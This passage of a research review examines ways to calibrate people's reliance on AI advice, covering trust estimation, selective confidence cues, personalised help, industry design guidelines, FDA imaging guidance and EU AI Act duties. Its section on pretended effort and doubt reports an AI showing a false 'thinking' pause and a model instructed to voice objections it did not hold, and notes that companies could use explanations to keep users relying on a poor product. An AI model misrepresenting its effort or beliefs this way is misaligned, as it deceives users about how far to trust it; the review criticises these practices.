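The low-trust comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the supporting explanations, though. To encourage people to read them, the researchers blocked the final decision for 15 seconds after the advice appeared. People who saw explanations therefore also had a forced pause, at a different point from the "thinking" pause. With another group that had the 15-second block but no explanation, the researchers could have separated the two effects.

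### Finding out how much someone trusts the AI

Asking participants to rate their trust did not seem to distort the experiment. When participants disagreed with the AI, those who gave ratings made the right final decision 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who did not. But few people would agree to rate their trust after every question they put to a chatbot, and most real users, unlike the participants, don't learn the correct answer after every problem.

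The researchers therefore tried to infer trust from what had happened so far. One of their five methods kept a running score:

New score = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old score

The outcome is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how quickly old results fade. The best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with people's own ratings. None of the methods was good at spotting moments of low or high trust. Their F1 scores were at most 0.5, where 1 means finding every such moment with no false alarms. A method that scores 0.5 might miss half of these moments, and half of its alarms might be false. Many users would then get an explanation they did not need, or one that pushed them the wrong way.

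Even a perfect measure of trust doesn't show whether the trust is deserved. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may do little harm when the AI is much more accurate than its user. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates both the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, and responds when the two differ by more than a small margin. Fifteen people tried it on hiring, financial or legal tasks.

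The prototype shows how easily the second estimate can go wrong. It started at 0.925, the language model's score on the general exam test MMLU, although the prototype's tasks were quite different. The chatbot therefore began every session by classing the user as too distrustful, and its standard message for such users was that they could rely on the system. When the chatbot classed users as too trusting and gave only a warning, the trust estimate stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. There was no group without warnings, so this only hints that the warnings were ineffective.

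### Predicting the decision instead

A system can do without trust ratings if it predicts what the user will do. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) present Pred-RC, a method that decides case by case whether to show the AI's confidence. They worried that showing it every time would annoy people, especially if a robot had to say it aloud, and that people would stop noticing it.

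Let p be the probability that the AI will do a task correctly, and r the probability that the person will give it the task. A model trained on other people's choices estimates r twice, with and without the confidence figure:

Benefit of showing the figure = |r without it − p| − |r with it − p|

Pred-RC shows the figure if the benefit exceeds a threshold set by the designer. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its explanation and example make the meaning clear.) In one case, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success, and the model predicted a 65.7% chance that the person would use the AI if they saw the figure and a 34.9% chance if they did not. Showing the figure would therefore reduce the gap between the AI's chance of success and the person's chance of using it from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points, a benefit of 30.8 points. Pred-RC showed the figure, and the person rightly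 chose the AI.

In another case, the model predicted a probability of about 96% either way, so the figure stayed hidden. But the person, who had recently watched the AI fail three times in a row, did the task alone, although the AI would have got it right.

Fukuchi and Yamada tested the method with 52 people on 60 CAPTCHA-style images of distorted text. For each image, people chose whether to type the text themselves or leave it to the AI. Their choices got worse as the system left out more confidence figures at random, but hardly suffered when Pred-RC decided which to leave out. The random group came from an earlier round of data collection, so the comparison was not fully randomised. Still, unlike the study of trust-based explanations, it provides evidence that the timing of interruptions matters, not just their number.

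Pred-RC's target is wrong, however, because it doesn't account for how good the person is at the task. When people typed the text themselves, they were right 84% of the time. Someone that accurate should always do the task alone if the AI has a 60% chance of success, but Pred-RC's target would be a 60% chance that they use the AI. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that the method needs to take people's own ability into account.

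### Adapting to the person

The tendency to over-rely on AI may be partly a stable trait. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people's over-reliance rates stayed stable throughout a session, although personality questionnaires could not reliably predict them. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) again had people treat fictional aliens, and measured over-reliance with probe questions on which the AI deliberately gave wrong advice. Two easy probe questions were enough to tell, with 92% accuracy, whether a participant was in the half that over-relied more.

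In the main experiment, 526 people answered two probe questions and then got one of four kinds of help. In the matched group, people who over-relied on the AI saw its advice immediately when it was certain and got no advice when it was uncertain, while the rest of the group almost always saw advice immediately. In the swapped group, each type of user got the other type's policy. The table shows how many percentage points people scored above or below the AI.

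| | Over-reliers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person | +3 | +5 |
| Swapped | −3 | +8 |
| Advice always first | −3 | +9 |
| Random mix, including no advice | −10 | +9 |

Matching helped the over-reliers significantly, but made no significant difference to the others or to all participants together. The table suggests that the system could more simply have skipped the probe questions and withheld uncertain advice from everyone, since this gave over-reliers +3 and the others +8. The others also worked faster that way, taking about 40 seconds per patient instead of 51. The simulated AI made this policy look better than it would in practice, because it was uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong, rather than merely second-best.

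Early experience with the AI also changed how people used it later. Among people who were not over-reliers, those given the random mix of help accepted 18% of wrong advice, while those in the matched group accepted 41%. The researchers suggest that the varied help had taught people to check the advice. If so, an adaptive system can change the habits it adapts to.

Other systems learn from data what help to offer. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a program learned from 142 people's decisions when to offer each of four kinds of help, including explanations without a recommendation and help on request. Its choices were based on the AI's uncertainty, the person's knowledge and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people prescribing exercise to fictional patients, the version designed for accuracy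 outperformed offering any one kind of help every time. According to Harvard's engineering school, people using it often did better than either they or the AI did alone. A version designed to teach people the task beat the accuracy version on learning only in the first experiment, and only among people who enjoyed effortful thinking less.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) used a model of how people react to an AI's written analyses to choose which ones to show. This made decisions more accurate and reduced over-reliance compared with simpler ways of presenting the analyses. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a tool that learns, as each person works, which form of support suits them. None of these three systems relies on trust ratings after each decision, so designers may not need to track trust from moment to moment.

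### Pretended effort and pretended doubt

The "thinking" message in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment was false, because the simulated AI did no thinking during the pause. A user could easily conclude that the AI had worked harder on this question and deserved more trust, although the answer was the same. The researchers say that designers should not misrepresent an AI's beliefs and should tell users that it is modelling their trust. A false display of effort fits badly with that principle, and it had almost no benefit, whereas the honest request to stop and consider the answer worked.

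Counter-explanations can mislead people too. GPT-4o had instructions to give reasons against an answer even if it believed the answer was correct. It gave these reasons when the user's trust was high, whether or not the answer was in doubt, so a user who takes them as the AI's own assessment is misinformed. The Llama version was less misleading because its objections came from reasoning the model had actually produced. A label such as "possible objections" would also help.

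Probe questions go further, since they require deliberately showing users wrong AI advice. In a hospital, this would be acceptable only with invented or past cases, but Swaroop and colleagues point out that doctors may realise a case is invented.

These methods may work less well if users know about them. Someone who knows that the AI will argue against itself whenever they rate their trust in it at 9 can ignore the argument or choose 8 instead. Keeping users uninformed is riskier, because a company that can detect falling trust could use supporting explanations to keep customers relying on a poor product. Srinivasan and Thomason also note that a company selling a tool to clinicians may worry more about over-reliance, for which it could be liable, than about under-reliance. It might then set the thresholds to limit its own liability, even if other thresholds would be better for patients.

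## How guidelines, products and laws combine the methods

Experiments usually test one or two methods at a time, but a product combines many. It comes with instructions and perhaps a training session, and its designers decide what to show with each answer and when. Published guidelines influence these decisions, and for some products the law does too. Much of what these guidelines and laws recommend or require has only indirect support from experiments.

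### Guidelines from Google and Microsoft

Google's People + AI Guidebook and Microsoft's HAX Toolkit are public collections of advice for people who design AI products. Both are meant to help users trust an AI when that trust is deserved and use their own judgment otherwise.

Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the Guidebook, tells designers to explain early on what a product can and cannot do. In one example, new users of a plant identification app learn that three quarters of its training examples came from North America and one quarter from South America. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* (2021) puts more emphasis on helping users understand how often the system makes mistakes. For instance, a fitness tracker may miss steps on stairs or count movements on a swing as steps. Designers can report performance figures, show alerts when performance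 is low, and avoid wording or numbers more precise than the system's performance justifies.

The alerts have better experimental support than a single performance figure, which did not make people more selective in the income experiment. Notices about an AI's weak cases helped in the bird task. The plant example falls between these two kinds of information because it describes the whole system, but users know which continent they are on and can apply the information.

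Google PAIR also recommends telling users what data the AI lacks. After dark, an app that suggests running routes should mention that it has no data on street lights, instead of just telling people to be careful. This seems like good advice because it points to something the runner can check and the app cannot. None of the experiments covered here tested a message about missing data. The closest was the simulated Mars landing, in which people who could see the weather relied less on an AI that failed in certain conditions.

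The chapter treats confidence scores as a kind of explanation. It warns that a misleadingly high score may lead people to accept a result blindly, as happened in the income experiment. It suggests leaving scores out when they would not affect a decision, and considering categories such as high, medium and low, each with a clear action for the user.

Designers are supposed to test such displays, but the suggested questions are about how much users trust a recommendation and how satisfied they are with the explanation. In the income and bird experiments, people's decisions changed while their ratings of the AI barely changed. A better test would give users some cases where the AI is right and some where it is wrong, and record what they do.

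The two companies' recommendations on timing address different matters from most of the experiments. Google PAIR recommends giving an explanation right after the user action it responds to, when cause and effect are easiest to connect. Microsoft's *Time services based on context* covers when an AI should act or interrupt, and suggests considering whether to postpone an alert while someone is driving. Research on security messages supports waiting for a quiet moment, but no experiment covered here compares explanations given right after a user's action with those given at another time. Neither recommendation addresses whether people should form their own opinion before they see the AI's.

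The companies also differ on when to explain. Google PAIR considers an explanation unnecessary when a product works as people expect. For example, a phone camera that described its adjustments to the light would only distract people. When the stakes are high, however, PAIR says designers should always explain why the AI made a recommendation. Microsoft's *Make clear why the system did what it did* (2021) says users should have access to an explanation, but advises designers to apply this "judiciously", because the mere presence of an explanation increases trust and may cause over-reliance.

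Microsoft's caution about explanations has stronger support. Explanations made people agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers as well as its right ones, and high stakes do not remove that problem. Google's example is fairly safe, though, because a runner recovering from an injury who is told that a route is flat and even can easily check this on the way. A written argument for a diagnosis may be much harder to check.

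Google advises designers to automate more "when trust is high, or risk of error is low". A low risk of error is a good reason to automate, but high trust seems not to be, because it may be misplaced. Srinivasan and Thomason improved decisions by doing roughly the opposite, giving users reasons for doubt when their trust was high.

### Second readers and concurrent readers

In medical imaging, a product's official description can specify when the advice appears. Second-reader software shows its findings only after the clinician has read the image alone, so it is an AI-second design. Concurrent-reader software makes its findings available at any time during the reading. The clinician can still look at the image first, but the design doesn't require it.

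Both second readers and concurrent readers are on the American market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised QuantX in 2017 as a second reader for breast MRI scans, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*. The consultancy Innolitics lists software from Overjet that the FDA cleared in 2023 as a concurrent reader to help dentists find dark areas around the roots of teeth on X-rays.

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that marks possible abnormalities on images. It names timing as one of the factors that can affect how well clinicians do with such software, along with the appearance and number of the marks and whether users know what the software is designed to find. It recommends a different experiment for each kind of reader:

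- For a second reader, clinicians read each image alone, then see the software's marks immediately afterwards and read it again.
- For a concurrent reader, clinicians read the images with and without the software in separate sessions, at least four weeks apart so that they are less likely to remember them.

In the first design, some of the improvement may come from looking at each image twice. The FDA mentions another possible comparison for software used as a second reader, in which two clinicians read each image. This is a harder test because it compares the software's help with that of a second clinician.

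Neither design compares the two orders. A second-reader label therefore indicates how clinicians are meant to use a product, but isn't evidence that they would do worse with concurrent advice. Experiments suggest that order affects how much advice clinicians accept, but no single order has always been better.

The guidance is not binding, but companies selling certain products, including software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, must show that the software improves readers' performance when they use it as instructed. This requirement is stricter than anything in the companies' guidelines because it calls for evidence about the particular product and its users.

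The measures the FDA suggests include sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom readers identify, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom they clear. However, these measures do not distinguish between judging advice better and merely accepting it. Companies could also use their existing data to approximate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, since the same clinicians usually read the same images with and without AI help.

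The FDA also advises against choosing extra test images according to how well the software does on them. Many laboratory experiments do this, often so that the AI is wrong half the time. The FDA's approach gives clinicians a more realistic impression of the software, but the test can include too few of its mistakes to measure over-reliance precisely.

### Training and labels for imaging software

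A companion FDA guidance document, also issued in 2022, covers training and labels for software that reads chest X-rays and scans of the lungs and colon. Training should explain the software's expected advantages and known limitations, such as an inability to find lung nodules that contain calcium. It should use a broad set of cases, including normal ones, and show typical examples of correct marks, false alarms, missed abnormalities, and healthy images correctly left unmarked. It should also help clinicians decide whether to use the software during or after their own reading, where the product allows a choice.

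The recommended label summarizes how clinicians performed with the software, and how many abnormalities the software found and false alarms it raised by itself. Where appropriate, it breaks these figures down by factors such as the size and type of abnormality. It also warns clinicians to review the whole set of images instead of relying on the marks alone. AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* reports that, for some products, the label must describe the intended reading protocol and the user training that goes with it.

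Showing users the software's failures as well as its successes makes sense, because users who see only successes cannot learn when to doubt it. The best direct support comes from the IntegrAI lessons, which used examples of both but helped in only one of two tasks. None of the experiments covered here tested the FDA's full combination of training, label and reading protocol.

Warning clinicians to review every image has weaker support than a design that makes them do it. Software used as a second reader shows its marks only after the clinician has completed a reading. A concurrent reader shows them during the reading, so a full review depends on clinicians continuing to follow the warning, and users of other software have learned to ignore warnings they see often.

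The FDA also partly addresses the problem of updates that disrupt what users have learned. A company may be able to skip a new study with clinicians if it tests the old and new versions on the same data and shows that the new one is better. The new version's marks, both right and wrong, must also be reasonably consistent with the old one's in location and extent. Bansal and colleagues' work on backward compatibility supports this condition, but how much consistency is "reasonable" remains open.

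### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, from deployers, such as hospitals and employers, who use it. Most of the Act's duties on human judgment apply only to "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act effective July 27, 2026. It rewrote the article on AI literacy and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14.

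The high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Imaging software already on the market by August 2028 will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can limit some duties for products whose safety laws offer at least equal protection.

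Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full amended text. Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who use high-risk systems, and Article 15 adds a duty to declare accuracy. According to EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, Article 86 lets people affected by an individual decision obtain an explanation of it if the decision was based on a system that the Act lists by use.

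The table sorts the main duties by method. "None found" means that no experiment covered here tested the duty or something close to it.

| Duty | Method | Support from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| State the system's accuracy in its instructions (Articles 13 and 15) | Context | Weak: one overall figure changes how much people rely on an AI, but not how selectively |
| State the circumstances that affect accuracy and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups (Article 13) | Context | Moderate: helps if people can recognise the cases and do better themselves |
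| Describe, where applicable, what the system can provide to explain its output (Article 13) | Explanation | Mixed: helps mainly when it makes an answer easier to check |
| Enable overseers to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Training and context | Mixed: warnings reduced copied errors in a simple task, but trained physicians still did worse with wrong advice |
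| Enable overseers to override or stop the system (Article 14) | None of the four | None found: the experiments on advice took the power to reject it for granted |
| Have two people verify each remote biometric identification (Article 14) | A second human check | None found |
| Support the AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Training | Mixed: one school workshop helped, other lessons had little or no measured effect on reliance |
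| Explain a decision to the person affected (Article 86) | Explanation | None found: it may help someone contest a decision, but comes too late to help the user make it |

Article 13 requires providers to state the accuracy of every high-risk system, but to describe its means of explanation only "where applicable". This emphasis on accuracy fits the evidence fairly well. The article requires performance figures for particular groups only "when appropriate", which is less helpful because these breakdowns are more useful than an overall figure.

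The information also goes to the deployer, which may be a hospital's purchasing department, and a radiologist who never opens the manual does not benefit from it. In the experiments, the people making the decisions saw the figures directly, often next to each answer. Article 14 narrows this gap by requiring providers to supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, "as appropriate and proportionate", but it does not require the figures to appear on the screen.

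Article 14 defines automation bias as a tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system. It has no clause about the opposite error, rejecting good advice, whereas Microsoft's guideline mentions both. A deployer could respond by telling staff to be sceptical of all advice, which could make decisions worse where staff already accept too little.

Neither article specifies whether users should see the AI's output before or after making their own assessment. Providers can build oversight measures into a system or leave them to the deployer, so requiring users to answer first could be one way to comply. Leaving the order open seems reasonable because the best order depends on how accurate the AI and its users are. But the articles also don't require providers to compare the two orders, and few are likely to do so without a reason.

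The rule on biometric identification comes closest to prescribing how people should check an answer. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. A second person might help because, in the face-matching experiments, a person and an AI sometimes made the same mistake. But the rule does not require either person to compare the faces before seeing the AI's match, so the match may influence both of them.

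Article 4 of the EU AI Act is already in force and applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to require them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. An amendment now requires them to "take measures to support" the development of that literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU justifies the change mainly by citing the burden on companies, especially small ones, and not by citing evidence about whether training works.

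The weaker wording is easier to defend than the reasons given for it, because no known lesson reliably keeps people from following wrong advice. But it lets an employer comply by buying a course without checking whether it changes how staff use AI. Article 4 does tell employers to consider people's knowledge and the context in which they will use the system. To do so, an employer could offer practice with the particular system, including its typical mistakes, much as the FDA recommends for imaging software.
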